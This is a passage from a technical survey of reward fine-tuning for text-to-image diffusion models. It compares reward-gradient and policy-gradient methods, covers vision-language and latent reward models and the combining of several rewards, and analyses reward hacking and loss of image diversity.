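| AlignProp, DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 48 minutes against about 23 hours to reach 2.8 |
| SRPO, DanceGRPO | FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 5.3 against 480 GPU-hours |
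| LeapAlign, MixGRPO | FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | GenEval score of 0.742 against 0.723 |

Clark and colleagues measured DRaFT's speed in reward queries (the number of images scored), not in hours. DDPO took 50,000 queries to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, so a 200-fold advantage at that score would mean about 250 queries for DRaFT. Counting queries is not obviously unfair to DDPO, since each of its images takes more generator computation than one of DRaFT-1's. But the setup favored direct gradients in other ways, because the aesthetic predictor is small and smooth and the training set had only 45 animal names. The two methods also were not run side by side. DDPO's developers supplied its scores after finding a bug in the reward code and rerunning their experiment.

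The AlignProp comparison is better controlled, because Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on four A100 GPUs with the same batch size and measured the time each took to reach a fixed score. They report a 25-fold speed-up, though their times imply about 29-fold. The target score of 2.8 was easy to reach because the original model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts. AlignProp reached 3.30 after 100 epochs and DDPO reached 2.87, so the timing covers the first tenth of AlignProp's improvement and nearly half of DDPO's. A higher target would probably have widened the gap.

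AlignProp's advantage held on unseen prompts, where it scored 3.32 on HPSv2 and DDPO scored 2.93. People also preferred AlignProp's pictures in 82% of comparisons for image quality and 64% for agreement with the prompt. But the AlignProp model had learned the reward well, while the DDPO model had barely started, so these comparisons do not show which method gives better pictures at equal reward.

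The SRPO figures imply that it used 90 times fewer GPU-hours than DanceGRPO, but the two methods had different goals. SRPO trains on its own two-prompt reward, and it left the ordinary HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, while DanceGRPO raised that score to 0.297. Direct-Align, which uses the same gradient method as SRPO with the ordinary reward, is a fairer comparison. It reached 0.294 in 16 GPU-hours. ReFL reached 0.298 in the same 16 GPU-hours, practically the same score as DanceGRPO with one-thirtieth of the GPU-hours.

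Even that ratio is uncertain, because Shen and colleagues did not report when DanceGRPO first reached its final score. The gains were also all small. ReFL's gain on the same generator in the LeapAlign experiments was about eight times as large. Neither approach had a clear advantage in the human ratings when the reward was the same. Annotators rated 3.7% of DanceGRPO's pictures excellent overall, compared with 3.9% of Direct-Align's and 3.1% of ReFL's. SRPO's 29.4% must come mainly from its different reward.

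LeapAlign and MixGRPO used the same reward, GenEval-style prompts and number of training iterations. Liang and colleagues did not compare GPU-hours, and the two methods may use different amounts of compute per iteration, so the comparison tests only final quality. LeapAlign's lead of 0.019 is only about one and a half times its standard error. LeapAlign did better on binding attributes to objects (66.0% against 56.3%) and on position (30.3% against 24.3%), while MixGRPO did better on counting (80.0% against 72.5%). MixGRPO also beat DRTune, the next-best direct-gradient method.

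In a second test on general prompts, the published MixGRPO model scored 0.369 on HPSv2.1, compared with 0.409 for LeapAlign. The MixGRPO model had been trained on three rewards at once, and it scored higher than LeapAlign on one of them, ImageReward (1.62 compared with 1.51).

None of the four comparisons uses a pass/fail reward for training, where policy gradients should have their largest advantage. The LeapAlign test comes closest because it evaluates on GenEval, a set of pass/fail checks. But both methods trained on HPSv2.1, and a policy-gradient method could have trained on the GenEval checks directly.

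For smooth preference rewards, the AlignProp timing and the comparison of ReFL with DanceGRPO both suggest that reward gradients give a roughly 30-fold saving. The two studies used different generators and policy-gradient methods, so their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but neither tuned the reinforcement learning side as carefully as its own method. The reward can also rise faster than the images improve. According to *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), ReFL quickly raised its training reward but learned to make over-detailed images full of high-frequency noise.

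### Finite differences: a method in between

McAllister and colleagues found a way to get a direction of improvement without differentiating the reward. Their method, Finite Difference Flow Optimization (FDFO), compares two similar images. It works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a starting noise, and run the sampling chain twice from that noise, adding a little different fresh noise each time. The two pictures mostly share a layout and differ in details.
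2. Score both, and compute the difference in reward, $\Delta R$, and the difference between the finished latents, $\Delta x$.
3. Divide $\Delta x$ by its mean square, so that pairs that happen to lie far apart do not dominate.
4. At every step of both chains, train the velocity to move the latent in the direction $\Delta R\,\Delta x$, which always points from the worse image to the better one.

The one-number example shows why the division in the third step helps. The samples 0.5 and 1.7 have rewards of 0.25 and 2.89, so the reward rises by 2.64 over a distance of 1.2, a slope of 2.2. For this reward, the slope between two samples always equals their sum, which is also the average of their pathwise estimates. The finite difference therefore matches the precision of the pathwise estimator without using a derivative. An image has thousands of dimensions, and one pair gives the slope along only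 one direction, so FDFO must still average over many pairs.

All these methods multiply the network's own derivative, $\partial v_i/\partial\theta$, by some vector at each trained step. Apart from the weight given to each step, they differ in that vector:

| Method | Vector at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| Full reward gradient | $g_{i-1}$, the reward's derivative at the next latent |
| DRTune | the reward's derivative at the scored image |
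| Policy gradient | $A\,\epsilon_i/s_i$, the step's own random noise times the advantage |
| FDFO | $\Delta R\,\Delta x$, divided by the mean square of $\Delta x$ |

Like DRTune, FDFO uses the same direction at every step of a chain. It assumes that changing an early latent in some direction moves the finished image in roughly the same direction. McAllister and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this holds on average if the Jacobian from the early latent to the image is positive semi-definite, meaning it never turns a change by more than a right angle. They cite evidence that diffusion samplers behave approximately this way, but counterexamples are possible.

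One experiment compared FDFO with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward combined PickScore with an answer from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on whether the image matched its caption. FDFO reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster in GPU time when both methods trained on 40-step chains, and 5 times faster than a quicker version of Flow-GRPO with 10-step chains. With PickScore alone, both methods worked well, and FDFO's main advantage was speed. The gap was much wider with the caption question alone, which was harder to learn.

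A series of variants separates the causes. The scores below are for prompt alignment on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark outside the training reward.

| Variant | After 200 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Flow-GRPO with FDFO's noisy sampler | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| The same, with finite differences instead of policy gradients | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Complete FDFO | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| FDFO with the true reward gradient | 81.5 | 83.7 |
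| Reward gradient backpropagated through the sampling steps | 66.7 | 68.8 |

Much of Flow-GRPO's disadvantage came from its sampler, which adds too much noise at some steps and gives the network slightly wrong noise levels. Correcting this closed half of the gap to FDFO after 200 epochs and about 70% of the gap in the best score. Replacing the policy gradient with finite differences then sped up learning considerably but raised the best score by only 0.1. Some of the disadvantage attributed to policy gradients in earlier comparisons with Flow-GRPO and its relatives may therefore have come from the sampler.

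The fifth variant replaces $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ with the reward's actual derivative at the finished image and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. This is close to DRTune's gradient, and it did no better than comparing pairs. One likely reason is that each update averaged over many images, while a precise gradient helps most when there are few. Each epoch used 864 images for four updates, whereas DRaFT used between 4 and 16 images per update.

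The pairs may also have the advantage of filtering out some pixel patterns that raise the score but do not occur in natural pictures. For small differences, $\Delta R$ is approximately the reward gradient multiplied by $\Delta x$, so averaging $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ keeps mainly the parts of the gradient that correspond to changes the generator makes. McAllister and colleagues did not test this explanation.

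The last variant did worse than Flow-GRPO, which is consistent with the exploding gradients that other groups saw in long chains. The experiment did not include truncated methods or LeapAlign, so the result is not evidence against them.

FDFO requires only a judgment of which of two images is better, so a person can supply the reward. One of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs in about four hours while the model trained on the answers, with no reward model involved. A direct-gradient method would first have to fit a reward model to those choices. The published examples improve visibly, but they reflect one person's taste and are presented without scores.

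### Use in production models

Developers' technical reports from 2025 describe both approaches, sometimes in the same model. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a ByteDance image generator for Chinese and English prompts, trained with a method similar to ReFL. The developers directly optimised the scores of three CLIP-based reward models, one each for prompt match, beauty and text rendering. They also looked into DDPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse images without a separate reward model. They judged optimising the rewards directly to be efficient and effective for combining several rewards, but the report gives no figures for the comparison.

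To keep training stable, the Seedream developers adjusted the learning rate, chose the denoising step carefully and averaged the weights over time. They trained the text encoder together with the generator and alternated between improving the generator and retraining the reward models on its new mistakes.

Tencent's developers combined the two approaches in *HunyuanImage 3.0*, a model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active at a time. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), after supervised fine-tuning they applied DPO to reduce distortions, then MixGRPO to improve prompt match, realism and beauty, and finally SRPO together with an in-house method called ReDA for more realism and clarity. They used SRPO to correct oversaturated colours, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture. This order makes sense because a policy gradient can use any reward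 and train the whole chain, and a reward gradient can then adjust fine detail quickly. But the report does not measure what each stage contributed, so it cannot show that this order is better than another.

The later Seedream reports are less specific. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* describes a switch from CLIP to vision-language reward models, which score an image by their probability of answering "Yes" to a question about it. *Seedream 4.0* (2025) describes training on human feedback for both image generation and editing. Neither names the algorithm in its account of this training.

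Developers use the name "reinforcement learning" for both approaches, so a reader can tell them apart only by checking whether the training differentiates the reward. The Seedream 2.0 developers call their ReFL-like stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, the Kandinsky 5.0 developers call their DRaFT-K stage "RL-based", and Tencent's report also describes SRPO as a reinforcement method.

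## What makes a reward usable for gradient training

A policy gradient needs only a number from the reward. A direct-gradient method needs a reward with three properties:

- The score has a useful derivative with respect to the pixels or the latent.
- The score ranks images well, so better images usually score higher.
- The gradient points towards better images, so a small step along it improves the picture as well as the score.

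The usual accuracy figures for reward models, such as PickScore's 70.5% agreement with users, measure only how well the models rank images. Training follows the reward's gradient, which can lead away from good images even when the ranking is very accurate.

### Good ranking with a bad gradient

Suppose two numbers describe an image: its quality $q$, and the strength $n$ of some pixel pattern that never occurs in natural pictures. Let the reward be

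$$r = q + 5n$$

Every natural picture has $n = 0$, so this reward ranks them perfectly. But its gradient is $(1, 5)$, which points mostly towards the unnatural pattern. A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the score by 5.1 and the quality by only 0.2.

More comparisons between natural pictures would not fix the reward, because a reward model's training loss depends only on score differences between training images. If $n$ is zero in all of these images, the coefficient 5 has no effect on the loss, so training does not change it.

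Adversarial examples exploit directions like this in real networks. An attacker follows a classifier's gradient to change a photograph's pixels slightly, until the classifier assigns it to the wrong class although it looks the same to a person. Small changes are enough because a 512×512 picture has 786,432 colour values, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

In a related experiment, Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to fine-tune the generator's weights, with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as the reward. They rewarded a high probability of the class "cat" while prompting the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The fine-tuned generator put cat-like textures on these animals and left their shapes mostly unchanged. Cat fur and cat shapes occur together in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that relies on texture can still recognise cats well, but here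 its gradient trained the generator to add the texture without the shape.

The result was a visible texture instead of invisible noise, probably because a generator can produce fur much more easily than an exact pattern of pixel errors. Training the weights therefore rules out some adversarial directions, but evidently not all.

Clark and colleagues also briefly tried plain CLIP similarity between image and prompt as the reward. The score rose, but the images got worse after many training steps.

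One way to test a reward's gradient is to train on that reward and measure the result with another. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875, a little under a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. PickScore's gradient therefore improves something that HPSv2 also measures, though the two models have the same CLIP architecture and may share some errors. The scores alone cannot establish whether the rest of the gain from direct training is real quality that PickScore misses or is specific to HPSv2.

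### CLIP-based scores

For PickScore and HPSv2, the gradient starts at the inner product of the image and prompt embeddings. It passes back through CLIP's image encoder, the resizing step that prepares the image for CLIP, and the generator's decoder to the latent.

Resizing discards a lot of detail. These encoders take an image of 224×224 pixels, so a 1024×1024 picture shrinks by a factor of 4.6 in each direction, and each pixel in the smaller image represents about 21 original ones. Fine grain that averages out within such a block does not affect the score, so the reward gradient neither adds nor removes it. The encoder then divides the smaller image into patches of 14×14 pixels, each covering 64×64 pixels of the original, an area that may contain the whole of a distant face.

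The gradient also depends on how the program resizes the picture. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each pixel of the smaller picture from only four original pixels. At this scale, 81% of the original pixels don't affect the score and receive no gradient. Smoothing the picture before resizing spreads the gradient over all the original pixels. The decoder somewhat reduces the difference between the two methods, because each position in the latent affects a neighbourhood of pixels.

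### Detectors, classifiers and compression

An object detector provides a more specific reward. Clark and colleagues used OWL-ViT, which takes a text query and returns boxes around matching objects, each with a confidence score. The number of boxes has no useful derivative, so they based the reward on either the sum of the confidences or the areas of the boxes. Both worked. They minimised the reward to remove people from a market scene and maximised it to add strawberries to a bowl of fruit. The bowls gained more strawberries during training. The sum of the confidences is only a rough substitute for a count, because in principle it could also rise if the existing strawberries became easier to recognise.

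A classifier works the same way. With a classifier for unsafe images as the reward, the images generated for the prompt "swimsuit" changed from mostly people in swimsuits to swimsuits laid flat.

For JPEG compression, the natural quantity is the file size, which is a whole number of bytes and therefore has no useful derivative. Clark and colleagues fixed the compression ratio at 4 and measured how much the picture changed:

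$$r(x_0) = -\lVert x_0 - d(c(x_0)) \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ compresses the picture and $d$ decompresses it. Standard JPEG software does not provide derivatives, so the reward used a version of the algorithm rewritten in JAX. The trained generator made pictures with plain backgrounds and smooth foregrounds. With the reward's sign reversed, it filled them with fine texture, and long training destroyed the content. One octopus had more than eight arms. The gradient matched the formula, but the formula did not measure whether the picture stayed recognisable.

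### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and predicts further text. It can serve as a reward in two ways. The first replaces the part that predicts words with a small network that outputs a score, and trains it on human comparisons. HPSv3 does this, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. The second leaves the model unchanged, asks it a question about the image, and uses the probability of the desired answer as the reward.

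Answer probabilities are differentiable because the model does not sample any words. The question and the desired answer are fixed, the image enters the model as continuous numbers, and the probability of that answer is a smooth function of those numbers.

For a yes/no question, let $z$ be the model's raw score (logit) for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". If no other answer is possible, the probability of "Yes" is $p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$. The reward could be $p$, $\log p$ or $z$ itself. All three rank images identically, but their slopes with respect to $z$ are very different:

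| Reward | Slope | Clear "No" ($z=-5$) | Undecided ($z=0$) | Clear "Yes" ($z=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| $z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $p$ as the reward, an image that clearly fails gives almost no gradient, although it needs the most correction. The log-probability gives a strong gradient that fades once the answer becomes "Yes". The gradient of the logit difference never fades, so training would keep increasing the difference long after $p$ is close to 1. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the logit difference to steer individual images during sampling, without changing the generator's weights.

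*Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) aimed to fix common-sense errors, such as a pen in a glass of water that does not look bent. GPT-4o wrote a question about the expected effect, and LoRA weights were trained on the log-probability of the desired answer, using gradients from the vision-language model Idefics2. On the benchmark CommonsenseT2I, the share of correct pictures from FLUX Schnell rose from 24.4% to 44.5%. With prompts that GPT-4o had expanded to spell out the scene, it rose from 50.7% to 62.0%. GPT-4o had written the questions and also judged the pictures, but because the gradient came from a different model, the results are fairly good evidence that it led to better images.

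Training took at most three minutes on one GPU, but each set of weights works for only one prompt and question. The question can also include a drawing. In one experiment, the program overlaid a red line on the generated picture, and the question was whether the horizon matched the line. This let the user move the horizon up or down.

A single yes/no question combines many possible faults in one number. *Diffusion-DRF* therefore asks several questions about each video, covering prompt match, physical plausibility and visual quality. Qwen2.5-VL first writes reference answers, each a "Yes" followed by an explanation of up to 512 tokens. For plausibility and quality, these answers describe a real video with the same caption. Training then raises the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answers, given the generated video.

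During training, each token's probability depends on the preceding words of the reference answer rather than the model's own output, so an early mistake cannot distort the rest of the answer. Words that follow from the grammar add little to the gradient because they are likely whatever the video shows, while words such as "red" or "falls", whose probability depends more on the video, can add more.

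The paper also uses heatmaps to show where the gradients are strongest. The gradients of VideoAlign, a reward model that gives a single score, were spread out and often in the wrong place, while those of the question-based reward were concentrated where the video departed from its prompt. The heatmaps come closer to testing the gradient itself than any ranking benchmark does, but they are selected examples. The training results are consistent with the heatmaps. On VBench-2.0, VideoAlign raised the generator's score by 0.56 points and Diffusion-DRF raised it by 2.39.

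### Latent reward models

All the rewards described so far take pixels as input, so the backward pass has to go through the decoder. Latent reward models score the latent directly. Most are built from an image generator, because its network already takes latents as input and has learned to handle noise.

DiNa-LRM, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a small scoring network on top. Training works as follows:

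1. Take two images for the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and encode both as latents.
2. Draw a random noise level $\sigma$ and add the same noise to both.
3. Score the two noisy latents, and adjust the model so that the preferred one scores higher.

Noise hides the differences between images, so the model should be less certain about noisy pairs. DiNa-LRM includes this in the predicted probability that people prefer the first image:

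$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r^+ - r^-}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores. A score difference of 0.5 gives a probability near 100% for clean latents, 73% at a noise level of 0.4, and 62% at 0.8.

Training on noisy latents also improved the scoring of finished images. Average accuracy on four test sets was 64.9% after training on clean latents alone, 70.7% with random noise levels, and 71.5% with the noise-dependent uncertainty as well. The model was most accurate at medium noise, so Liu and colleagues add noise at level 0.4 even to finished latents before scoring them. The added noise could also make the gradient more reliable by averaging the reward over many nearby latents, but they did not test this.

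The table separates the HPDv3 test set from the other three test sets. DiNa-LRM and HPSv3 both learned from the HPDv3 dataset. Each figure is the percentage of human choices that the model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Built on | HPDv3 | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 58.7 | 67.5 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 64.7 | 71.9 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 76.0 | 74.4 |
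| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels combined | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 74.9 | 71.7 |

DiNa-LRM nearly matches HPSv3 on test data from the dataset DiNa-LRM was trained on. It is no better than HPSv2 on the other test sets, although one of those is HPSv2's own.

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models of about 2 billion parameters. One, built from a cut-down version of the same generator, predicted 74.0% of choices on HPDv3, while a version of HPSv3 predicted 66.3%. At this size, a generator seems to be the better starting point. Larger generators have not helped so far, since Liu and colleagues got slightly lower accuracy from FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters.

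The main attraction of a latent reward for gradient training is that it needs less memory and computation. When Liu and colleagues used ReFL to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1024×1024 images, the latent reward DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3, with 71% less computation for the reward and 46% less for the optimisation phase. Some of this reduction must come from DiNa-LRM's smaller size rather than the missing decoder, because HPSv3 has several times as many parameters.

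PickScore, which neither run used for training, also rose faster over the 150 updates in the run trained with the latent reward. This suggests that the latent reward's gradient was useful, although both runs used the same settings and HPSv3 might have done better with settings chosen for it.

A latent reward works only in the latent space it was trained in. Liu and colleagues could use their reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large because it shares its latent space with the Medium version, but a generator with a different decoder needs a new reward model. Because a latent reward skips the decoder, it can also miss flaws that appear only in the pixels. Latent rewards can be hacked too. In *CoRe* (2026), training a video generator against a fixed latent reward raised the score while measures of quality fell.

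*DiT-Reward* (2026) also builds a reward from a generator, mainly to score finished latents without decoding them.

### Scoring latents early in the chain

A latent reward can train early steps without a long backward pass only if its scores are reliable at high noise. *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeFlowCritic, a reward model that measures prompt match.

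The reward model was trained on only 5,007 images, each with one correct prompt and several wrong ones that have graded scores. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, a prompt with one wrong colour scores 0.75, one with both colours wrong scores 0.5, and one with both objects wrong scores 0. In the test, the model had to score the correct prompt above all the wrong ones for the same noisy latent, which random guessing would achieve about 15% of the time. Timesteps run from 0 for a clean latent to 1,000 for pure noise.

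| Reward model | 465 | 602 | 707 | 780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, unchanged | 58.4% | 22.7% | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on the same data | 92.2% | 85.1% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| DeFlowCritic | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.8% | 91.0% |

The vision-language model received decoded noisy images, which are unlike anything in its ordinary training, and even fine-tuning only partly made up for that.

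Khan and colleagues used DeFlowCritic for policy-gradient training and did not differentiate it, so their results provide little evidence about its gradient. They do show how much ranking accuracy matters. A version with the generator's layers frozen ranked fewer than 30% of the test images correctly, and training with it lowered the generator's score on GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, from 18.1 to 3.3 or less. Training with the full DeFlowCritic raised the score to 21.4.

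Even the full model worked better when it did not score the noisiest latents. Khan and colleagues first ran a few sampling steps to denoise them to timestep 602, which raised the GenEval2 score from 20.4 to 21.4. A direct-gradient method could do the same, but it would have to backpropagate through those extra steps, reintroducing some of the Jacobians that early scoring was meant to avoid.

Other papers handle unfinished latents differently. *LatSearch* (2026) labels each unfinished latent for training with the finished video's score, weighted by the latent's similarity to the final one. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) predicts an uncertainty for each latent, rather than one for each noise level, and uses it to set how much reward feedback each denoising step receives.

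### Stand-ins for rewards without a derivative

Some rewards have no usable derivative, such as a pass/fail check or the answer of a commercial model that returns only text. A direct-gradient method can still use such a reward by replacing it with a differentiable network that predicts it, trained on generated images and their true scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) does this with a compact latent reward model for few-step video generators. The model can imitate any kind of pixel-based reward, and training avoids backpropagating through the decoder or a large reward model.

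A stand-in reward adds its own errors. If the true reward is $r$ and the stand-in predicts $r + e$, the gradient also contains the gradient of the error $e$, which can be large even where $e$ is small. For instance, an error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

Making the stand-in smoother avoids such slopes but introduces another error. In the earlier pass/fail example, where a number $x$ passed if it exceeded 2, replacing the threshold with a smooth curve gives these estimates of the true derivative, 0.242:

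| Estimator | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with the true reward | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Pathwise, steep stand-in, $\operatorname{sigmoid}(100(x-2))$ | 0.242 | 4 |
| Pathwise, gentle stand-in, $\operatorname{sigmoid}(x-2)$ | 0.178 | 0.004 |

The gentle stand-in underestimates the derivative by about a quarter, but its estimates vary so little that a dozen samples determine their average to within 10%. The policy gradient needs about 600 samples for the same precision. Accepting a moderate bias in size may be worthwhile when each sample is an image that takes a lot of compute to generate. It is safe in this example because there is only one direction to move in, and the gentle curve rises in that direction everywhere. A network that predicts scores from thousands of numbers can also get the direction wrong.

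A learned stand-in for the true reward is most likely to be wrong on images unlike those it was trained on. Uehara and colleagues warn that when the stand-in is learned from a fixed dataset, fine-tuning moves the generator towards images with high predicted rewards, including some outside the data whose true reward is low. Scoring new images with the true reward during training can correct these errors, but it requires some of the evaluations that the stand-in was meant to avoid.

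### Combining rewards

Developers often want a picture that scores well on several rewards at once. The simplest way is to add them with weights:

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad \nabla r = \sum_k w_k \nabla r_k$$

The second equation shows that each reward's influence depends on the size of its gradient, which has little to do with the reward's importance. If two gradients are at right angles and one is 200 times as large as the other, their unweighted sum points within 0.3 degrees of the larger one, and the reward with the smaller gradient has almost no effect. An optimiser such as AdamW doesn't correct this, because it receives only the sum.

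For their large DRaFT run, Clark and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 10, HPSv2 a weight of 2 and the aesthetic score a weight of 0.05. They say the weights differ so much because the three rewards have gradients of very different sizes, and they chose the values by trying a few settings and looking at the images. With these weights, a gain of 0.01 on PickScore counts as much as a gain of 0.05 on HPSv2 or 2 points on the aesthetic score.

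Weights like these suit one set of reward models and one generator, and gradient sizes may change during training. An alternative is to scale the rewards' gradients at the image to the same length before adding them. This adds little computation, because the sum still needs only one backward pass through the sampling chain. But it would also amplify the weak, noisy gradient of a reward that has nearly reached its maximum.

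Balancing the sizes of the gradients does not resolve conflicts between rewards. Khan and colleagues saw such a conflict in policy-gradient training, where a reward's influence depends on the spread of its scores instead of the size of its gradient. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's checks alone raised its GenEval2 score from 18.1 to 22.7. Adding the aesthetic predictor as a second reward improved the aesthetic score but lowered GenEval2 to 12.5, below the original model's score.

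Developers can also choose the reward weights after training. Clark and colleagues trained separate LoRA corrections for PickScore and HPSv2, then added them in different proportions without further training. The sample images blended the two styles smoothly.

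## Reward hacking and loss of diversity

Training on a reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It can also lead to mode collapse, in which the generator loses diversity until it makes nearly the same image for many starting noises or even many prompts.

Reward hacking and loss of diversity can occur separately. Reward hacking has occurred if a generator draws a thousand different portraits, all with plastic-looking skin, because the reward model scores such skin highly. If a generator produces the same excellent photograph for every dog prompt, it has lost diversity even though the photograph's high score is accurate.

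Detecting reward hacking requires a second evaluation of each image, for instance by human raters. To detect a loss of diversity, evaluators must compare images with each other. They cannot detect it from the average reward, which is the same for a hundred copies of one image as for a hundred different images that each have the same score as that image.

Papers often use "reward hacking" for both exploiting flaws in the reward and losing diversity. Clark and colleagues use the term for a model that converges on one high-scoring image, as do Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The shared name makes their causes harder to discuss, because a flawed reward explains the first failure much better than the second.

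### What the images look like

The fastest reported collapse was in AlignProp, where full backpropagation led the model to generate the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Collapse was slower when Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures.

Jena and colleagues show a milder case. They used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion XL with PickScore as the reward, then generated six images for the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic". The images scored highly and still matched the prompt, but they lacked the variety of poses and backgrounds in the original model's pictures.

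Other models still produced varied images, but the images matched what the reward scored highly instead of what the prompt described. The large DRaFT model trained on three rewards sometimes produced detailed pictures when prompted for a simple drawing. Jena and colleagues found that models trained on HPSv2 made dreamy, cartoon-like images even when the prompt contained the word "photo". Their PickScore models produced more sexual or otherwise unsafe images, including for innocent prompts. The likely source is PickScore's training data, since many users of the Pick-a-Pic app had requested such images.

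Each reward model also seems to leave a characteristic look. Shen and colleagues list these biases:

- HPSv2 favours reddish tones.
- PickScore favours purple images.
- ImageReward favours overexposed areas.

They add that popular reward models tend to score smooth images with little detail more highly. They give no measurements for the colour biases, so the list is best read as the experience of people who have trained with these rewards.

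Colour casts are probably common because they are easy to learn. A tint can raise the score of every picture, so the gradients from all the prompts in a batch push the weights in the same direction. A correction that helps only one prompt is not reinforced by the gradients from the others.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show a fine-tuned generator producing an oily, over-rendered image from a prompt for a minimalist picture. The reward model, HPSv2.1, scored it highly. When they added the word "realistic" to the reward model's prompt, the score of a glossy picture fell. The reward model can evidently detect gloss but doesn't penalise it under an ordinary prompt.

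### Why maximising the average reward leads to collapse

Clark and colleagues blame hacking on deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues disagree and blame the objective. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Training maximises the average reward and nothing else.
2. The reward scores one image at a time.
3. The generator can represent any distribution of images for a prompt.
4. For each prompt, one image scores higher than all others.
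5. Training continues until the average can rise no further.

An average can never exceed the largest value that goes into it. For a prompt $c$, let $p(x \mid c)$ be the generator's distribution over images $x$. Then

$$\int p(x \mid c)\, r(x, c)\, dx \;\le\; \max_x r(x, c)$$

For a prompt $c$, the expected reward is highest only when all the probability lies on the top-scoring image $x^*$. The generator that maximizes it is therefore a point mass, $p^*(x \mid c) = \delta(x - x^*)$, which makes the same image from every starting noise.

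Suppose a prompt has three possible pictures, with scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. A generator that makes all three equally often averages 0.31, while one that always makes the third averages 0.32. The difference in quality may be too small to see, but any probability left on the other two pictures lowers the average.

If several images tie for the highest score, the generator can produce any mixture of them and score equally well, so the objective permits some variety but does not encourage it.

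A generator whose image is a single number shows how the variety disappears during training. Let the image be $x = m + s\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and training adjusts the centre $m$ and the spread $s$. Let the reward peak at 3:

$$r(x) = -(x-3)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r] = -(m-3)^2 - s^2$$

Even when $m$ is already 3, so that the typical image is perfect, training can raise the average reward by shrinking the spread $s$. With a learning rate of 0.05, each update multiplies $s$ by 0.9, and after 50 updates only about 0.5% of the original spread remains. Pathwise gradients and policy gradients estimate the same derivative, so on average both shrink the spread equally.

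The spread shrinks because the reward curves downwards around its peak. With a linear reward, such as $r(x) = x$, the average reward equals the mean $m$, so training does not change the spread $s$. Collapse should therefore occur mainly when the generator is near a peak. This fits the DRaFT runs, in which the images improved before they converged.

### What the argument does and doesn't explain

The proof doesn't depend on how training estimates the gradient, so it applies to every algorithm that maximises the average reward. It also applies to any reward that scores images separately, which explains why dropout didn't prevent collapse when Clark and colleagues tried it. Dropout switches off a random part of the aesthetic predictor each time it scores an image, and the generator collapsed even with 95% of the predictor switched off.

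Jena and colleagues point out that the random choice $u$ of what to switch off does not depend on the image. The objective can therefore average over it first:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_u[r_u(x)] = \mathbb{E}_x[\tilde r(x)], \qquad \tilde r(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[r_u(x)]$$

The result, $\tilde r$, is just another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

Jena and colleagues prove that the generator inevitably collapses onto a single picture for each prompt, although they call this result the inevitability of reward hacking. The quality of that picture depends on the reward, so a perfect reward would yield the best possible picture, while one that favours gloss would yield a glossy one. Clark and colleagues are therefore right that better rewards would reduce hacking, but Jena and colleagues are also right that better rewards of the same kind would not preserve variety. Preserving variety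 requires a different objective, such as one that penalises distance from the original model, or a reward that scores several images together.

The third premise is false for real networks, which cannot represent every distribution. LoRA restricts them further, but this does little to prevent collapse in practice, since the DRaFT models that collapsed used LoRA.

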